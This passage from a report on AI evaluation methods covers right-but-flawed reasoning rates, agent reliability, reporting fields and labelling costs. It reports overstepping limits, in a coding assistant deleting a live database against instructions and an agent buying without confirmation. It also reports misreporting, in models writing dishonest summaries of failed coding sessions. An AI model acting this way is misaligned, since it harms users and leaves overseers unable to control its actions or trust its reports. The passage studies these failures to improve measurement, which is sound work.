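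The five wrong patches for such a task also tended to resemble each other, which suggests that the model misread the task the same way each time rather than failing by chance. One task involved Astropy, an astronomy library that silently converted a certain kind of array when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but in all five runs Claude 4.5 Sonnet kept it and added a warning.

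These patches failed the tests, so they are not right answers with flawed reasoning, but they show how well a much simpler predictor can work. On most tasks, each model succeeded either every time or never, so one test result was a good guide to the next run on the same task. A reasoning label would have to give an evaluator more information than a second attempt does, and running a second attempt often takes less work than labeling the reasoning.

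Mehta also looked for warning signs that need no tests. Shorter runs were more likely to be silent failures, but the correlation was weak (−0.26), explaining about 7% of the variation. Mehta also calculated it across all four models together. GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps per run and had 19 silent failures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 78.5 steps and had 4. Some or all of the correlation could therefore come from differences between models, just as difficulty creates the gap in the invented example.

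Asking for more reasoning did not help. When Mehta made the agents state their understanding of the bug and their plan before editing, the share of patches that passed went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and on 26 tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were. One of their measures scores each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

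Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, unlike the coding agents in Mehta's study, so how well one success predicts the next seems to depend on the task. The agents' stated confidence may also help predict failures. In recent models it matched average accuracy better than before, but on GAIA it did not get noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures.

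Rabanser and colleagues also cite incidents from deployed systems. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The claim is about failures like these, but nobody had labelled the reasoning behind these systems' earlier successes. The list also has no comparison group. Even if all these agents had reasoned badly in testing, agents that never caused an incident might have reasoned just as badly.

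### How close the evidence comes to deployment

| Study | Label for the reasoning | Outcome | Distance from deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puduppully and colleagues | Exact, from a program | Accuracy on longer problems | Very far: tiny models, synthetic problems |
| Romanou and colleagues | Score from a judge that saw the answer | Accuracy of the same response | Far: multiple-choice questions |
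| Han and colleagues | None | Same problem, reworded | Far: school mathematics, small models |
| Ren and colleagues | Verdict from a panel of models | Same questions, shortcuts forbidden | Far: exam questions |
| Rabanser and colleagues | None | Repeated and altered agent tasks | Middle: realistic tools, simulated customers |
| Mehta | None, only the length of the run | Repeated attempts at real bugs | Middle: real code, no users |
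| METR | None | Maintainers' decisions | Near: real reviewers, hypothetical merges |

The studies that label reasoning are all far from deployment, and the studies nearer to it don't include such labels. Using them together to argue that flawed reasoning causes failures in use would require an assumption that none of them tests.

### Reasons to doubt the claim

Many reasoning flaws are harmless. Yeadon and colleagues examined 24 physics solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, and the flaws were harmless in all but 2. Traces for iGSM problems can also have harmless flaws. In one problem, the number of salivary glands per manatee is defined as equal to the number of manatees per marsh. A trace that used the second quantity in place of the first would be invalid under the checker's rules, but it would give the right answer whatever the numbers were.

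If a label covers mostly harmless flaws, it will predict later failures poorly, even if the serious flaws often lead to them. Suppose that valid solutions and solutions with harmless flaws lead to later failure 10% of the time, and solutions with serious flaws 60% of the time. If 2 of every 24 flawed solutions have serious flaws, the flawed group would fail about 14% of the time, compared with 10% for the valid group. An evaluator would need roughly 950 solutions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

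The natural reply is to label serious flaws separately, and one of the two serious cases shows why this could work. The model had to count the values in a physical spectrum that lie below 14. It wrongly argued that the values above zero come in identical pairs. Two of them are in fact about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. If the cut-off had been 11.8, only one of the two would have been below it, and no argument from identical pairs could have given the right count.

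Short traces cause a different problem, because a grader may treat a missing step as a flaw when the model could do the step. The rubric in *Brittlebench* marks down missing steps, yet Claude Opus 4.5 answered 92.0% of the unaltered questions correctly without any written reasoning, compared with 93.0% when it reasoned in writing. For questions like these, a missing step is almost no evidence of whether the model will get the next question right. Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking for a complete solution, so that an omission at least departs from the instructions. They can also give more attention to gaps on hard questions, where a model is less likely to have done the missing work internally.

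The problem gets worse as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A gap in the written reasoning that indicated a guess in a 2024 model may indicate an obvious step in a 2026 one. A predictive link established for one model could therefore disappear in its successor, so evaluators would have to retest it for each new model.

A developer who worries about a particular flaw can often test for it without waiting for that research, by writing a variant on which the flawed method gives the wrong answer and having the model solve it several times. For example, the problem could ask for the missing leg of a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 13 and a leg of 5. If the model keeps giving the flawed method's answer, 9, the flaw is real and will cause more errors. If it keeps answering 12, the model can do the problem, and the fault was probably limited to the earlier solution.

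## What a routine report should contain

Evaluation bodies now advise testers to keep and read models' transcripts, but the main official guidance does not recommend labeling each one for validity. That guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which nine countries and the European Union wrote for outside evaluators. It recommends saving full logs, publishing uncertainty intervals, comparing automated graders with human labels on a representative sample, and reading transcripts for cheating and other problems. An evaluator could follow all these recommendations and still publish only final-answer accuracy.

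The network built partly on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes NIST's practices as voluntary and says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from NIST's AI centre, CAISI, describes joint work with the UK AI Security Institute on tools that search transcripts for problems such as cheating.

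Agent benchmarks typically publish only passes and failures, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have also started to release logs, so outsiders can label those runs themselves.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes related measurements, according to a summary by Digital Applied (2026). One coding evaluation combines hidden tests with checks for bad coding patterns. In another, models summarised a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither evaluation measures whether a model's reasoning supports a correct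 answer.

Research papers come closer. IneqMath reports joint accuracy for inequality problems, and Ren and colleagues give accuracy, the right-but-flawed rate and joint accuracy for eleven models. Readers can work out the four cells from their table. For GPT-5.5, 38.0% of solutions were right without a shortcut, 10.1% right with one, 11.9% wrong with one and 40.0% wrong without one. The 40.0% is not the share with a wrong answer and valid reasoning, because honest errors do not count as shortcuts under the tested-ability rule. Ren and colleagues do not give intervals for these rates, a second expert's label for each solution, or the judges' error rates on right answers alone.

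### The fields

| Field | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Questions and model | Number of questions and attempts, model version and settings, missing responses, excluded questions |
| Answer check | Method, tolerance and error rate on known answers |
| Four counts | Right and valid, right and flawed, wrong and valid, wrong and flawed |
| Three rates | Final-answer accuracy, joint accuracy and right-but-flawed rate, with 95% intervals |
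| Validity rule | Full wording, with examples of hard cases |
| Text graded | Raw trace, summary or final solution |
| Graders | People's qualifications, or the model, version and prompt; whether they saw the reference answer |
| Human agreement | Two-by-two table of labels before discussion, and kappa |
| Automated grader's errors | Sensitivity and specificity on right answers, with the counts behind them, and the corrected rate |
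| Difficulty | The four counts at each level |

Excluding questions can change a result substantially. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as database errors and ambiguous instructions. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Evaluators should report results with and without the tasks they exclude. The cell for wrong answers with valid reasoning is a good place to look for faulty questions.

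A report should also specify what text the graders read. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) used an automated grader to check whether models' stated reasoning fitted their answers. Under the default settings, GPT-5.4 returned no reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned a summary, and DeepSeek V4 Pro returned long traces. On one set of questions, the grader found a mismatch in 26.0% of Gemini's responses and 15.0% of DeepSeek's. Some of that difference could come from comparing summaries with full traces.

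The choice of grader can matter even more. When Ren and colleagues had three models audit the same 300 solutions, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.4% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. A majority vote flagged 29.5%, and a rule requiring all three to agree flagged 22.0%.

A grader that is good at finding one kind of fault may be poor at finding another. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), graders' performance varied widely by model and type of fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, could barely tell which transcripts contained tool failures.

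Many papers do not report human agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected agreement figure. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. Some of the 26 used fixed programs as graders, so they had no second rater whose agreement could be measured.

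Caban wants agreement between graders to be a required field and suggests minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for results that decide whether to deploy a model. But measures like alpha fall when flaws are rare, so agreement could fall below a fixed minimum because the model is good.

Evaluators should set difficulty levels before they grade. If a benchmark has none, they can estimate difficulty from other models' answers. NIST tested a statistical method for this on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method gave a difficulty estimate for each question as well as overall accuracy.

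### A specimen: MathOlympiadEval

The table below shows the report for the 146 MathOlympiadEval problems that have a final answer. The intervals were added here and calculated from the published counts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Questions | 146 competition problems, one solution each |
| Models | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B; **separate results not reported** |
| Answer check | Automatic comparison with a reference answer; **error rate not reported** |
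| Right and valid | 58 |
| Right and flawed | 59 |
| Wrong and valid | 0 |
| Wrong and flawed | 29 |
| Final-answer accuracy | 80.1% (74% to 87%) |
| Joint accuracy | 39.7% (32% to 48%) |
| Right-but-flawed rate | 50.4% (41% to 59%) |
| Validity rule | Strict: every step must follow from the problem and earlier steps |
| Text graded | Probably the final solution, which averages five steps; **not stated clearly** |
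| Graders | Mathematics graduate students, who saw the reference solution and the result of the answer check |
| Human agreement | **Not reported**; labels went through three rounds of review |
| Automated grader's errors | Not needed for these rates, because people labelled every solution |
| Difficulty | By source only: CMO preliminary, IMO and OpenMathReasoning |

A short version could read: "80% right, 40% right with valid reasoning (strict rule, human graders)."

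The missing agreement figure is the most serious gap. The interval of 41% to 59% accounts only for which problems happened to be sampled. If a second team applied the same rule but accepted 10 of the 59 solutions marked as flawed, the rate would fall to 42%. Separate results for the two models would be easy to add, because Guo and colleagues recorded which model wrote each solution.

Guo and colleagues give F1 scores for the automated graders they tested on the same dataset, but not sensitivity and specificity on right answers. Anyone who wanted to use one of those graders to estimate a right-but-flawed rate would have to measure both first.

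### How many solutions to label

For a random sample of right answers, the number of labels needed is approximately:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *E*²

Here *p* is the expected right-but-flawed rate and *E* is the margin of error. For a rate near 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03², or about 384 right answers. A model with 80% accuracy would need to attempt about 480 questions to get that many right, and one with 40% accuracy would need about 960.

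| Expected rate | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 138 | 384 | 864 |
| 20% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |
| 50% | 384 | 1,067 | 2,401 |

These numbers are for one overall rate. An evaluator who wants the same precision at each of three difficulty levels needs three such samples. To compare two models, an evaluator needs about 680 right answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15%, if the two samples are independent.

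Several solutions to the same question give less information than the same number of solutions to different questions, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. With *m* solutions per question and a correlation of *r* between their labels, the required number of solutions is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With four solutions per question and a correlation of 0.5, the requirement rises from 384 solutions to 960.

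Stratified sampling, in which people label separate random samples of the solutions that an automated grader flags and passes, can reduce the number of human labels. If the evaluator divides the labels between the groups in the most efficient way, the number needed is:

*n* = 1.96² × [*W*₁√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + *W*₂√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / *E*²

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are the shares of right answers that the grader flags and passes, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group that are truly flawed. If 10% of right answers are truly flawed and the grader has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it flags 17% of right answers. About 47% of those are flawed, compared with 2.4% of the ones it passes. The formula gives 192 labels, half the original number: 77 for flagged solutions and 115 for passed ones. With a grader as weak as the solution-hacking panel, it gives about 304, a saving of only a fifth.

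The 115 passed solutions would include only about three flawed ones, with a 6% chance of including none. If they included none, the estimate would be about 8%, and an ordinary interval would be too narrow. Evaluators should use an interval designed for small counts.

Measuring a grader's sensitivity takes many more labels. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points, an evaluator needs about 61 right answers with flawed reasoning. If 10% of right answers have flawed reasoning, the evaluator must label roughly 610 randomly chosen right answers to find that many. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists the sample size needed to validate such graders as an open question. A routine report can give the sensitivity from whatever sample it has, with a wide interval.

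### What it costs

Human time accounts for nearly all the cost. Labeling the olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify took an average of 90 minutes each. At that rate, 384 solutions would take 576 hours and 192 would take 288. Having a second expert label a tenth of the smaller sample would add about 29 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the smaller sample would cost about $32,000 per model, including the second expert's time. Easier solutions that take 10 minutes each would cost about a ninth as much.

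Automated grading is cheap by comparison. Based on Guo and colleagues' estimates for 204 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than 5 cents per solution as a single judge. OpenAI's o1 cost about 28 cents and had a lower F1 score, so a more expensive grader is not always better. (These are 2025 prices.)

An evaluator who can't afford 192 expert labels could have experts label a random sample of 100 and publish the rate from that sample. If the rate is near 10%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a 10% rate from a 30% rate, but not to rank models with similar rates.

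### One score or four counts

A single score is easier to put on a leaderboard, but very different models can get the same one. Suppose that a score gives half a point for a right answer and half for valid reasoning, and that two models each attempt 100 questions:

| | Right, valid | Right, flawed | Wrong, valid | Wrong, flawed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 65 |
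| Model B | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 65 |

Model A often reaches right answers through bad arguments, while model B reasons well but makes mistakes in the final step, yet both have a joint accuracy of 50%. If a leaderboard has room for only one number, joint accuracy is the better choice because its meaning is clear, but the leaderboard should link to the four counts. Rankings by final-answer accuracy and by joint accuracy can differ, as they do for science questions and customer-service agents.

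Another problem with a strict gate, which fails a response for any fault, is that the result depends on how many things the grader checks. According to figures copied by a commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread, Claude Mythos 5 met on average 92.0% of the individual criteria on a legal benchmark, but met all of them on only 16.91% of tasks. If failures were independent, about 21 criteria per task would produce that gap, and with five criteria the model would pass about 66% of tasks.

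Severity weights avoid this but can hide the worst cases. Rabanser and colleagues weight an agent's worst violation on each task at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on severity. To get the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An agent with minor violations on 20% of tasks scores 0.95, the same as an agent with severe violations on 5%. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare catastrophes.

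The simplest approach is to keep the strict gate but divide the right-but-flawed count into serious and minor flaws. A flaw is serious if the solution no longer establishes the answer once the faulty step is removed. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, the right-but-flawed rate is 15.6% if every error counts and 1.3% if only serious ones do. Readers need both figures, and they can't recover them from a single score, however it is weighted.

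### Public rules, private questions

A report should include the grading rule, even though some developers may want to keep it secret because a model trained to satisfy it could learn to disguise its flaws. Without the rule, readers cannot interpret a right-but-flawed rate, and outside experts cannot challenge a label. Ren and colleagues released their written guidelines for annotators.

In the same study, models took fewer shortcuts when they were told the rule, so a report should also state whether the model was told the rule during the test.

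The questions and the labelled solutions used to test the grader are better candidates for secrecy. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST already has a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle images and text. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that developers worried about trade secrets or privacy redact logs and give independent evaluators controlled access. Outsiders could then relabel a sample without the questions leaking into training data.

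### When checking the answer is enough

Some people object that reasoning doesn't matter if the result is right and someone can check it. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how a model will behave later, so evaluators need to know whether a success would survive a small change in the task or the software. Benchmarks do have that purpose, but the reply doesn't justify grading every trace, because no study has yet shown that validity labels predict later failures better than a second attempt or a well-chosen variant of the question.

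The objection is strongest when the check is available for each output in actual use, not just on a benchmark with an answer key, and covers everything the user needs.

| Task | What an independent check can establish | Grade the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a large number | The factors multiply to the right number | No |
| Draw up a timetable | It meets every stated constraint | No |
| Prove an agreed formal statement in Lean | The proof is valid | No |
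| Find all solutions to an equation | The listed solutions work, but not that the list is complete | Yes |
| Write software | It passes the tests, which may miss bugs | Usually improve the tests and review the code first |
| Change a customer's booking | The final record is right, but not that the agent followed the rules | Grade the conduct |
| Explain a method to a pupil | The final answer is right | Yes |
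| Derive a formula for engineers to reuse | It works for the values tested | Yes, unless tests cover the full range of use |

The equation example shows why the word "checkable" should be used carefully. Anyone can check that *n* = 1 works by substituting it into the equation, but showing that no other value works requires an exhaustive search or a valid argument.

In teaching and proof-writing, the argument is the product, so joint accuracy should be the main result and expert grading is worth its cost.

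Ren and colleagues recommend reporting joint accuracy only for benchmarks that require derivations. For a mixed benchmark such as HLE, they recommend deciding subject by subject. An evaluator with a limited budget could grade the reasoning on HLE's mathematics and physics questions and report only final-answer accuracy on its general-knowledge questions.
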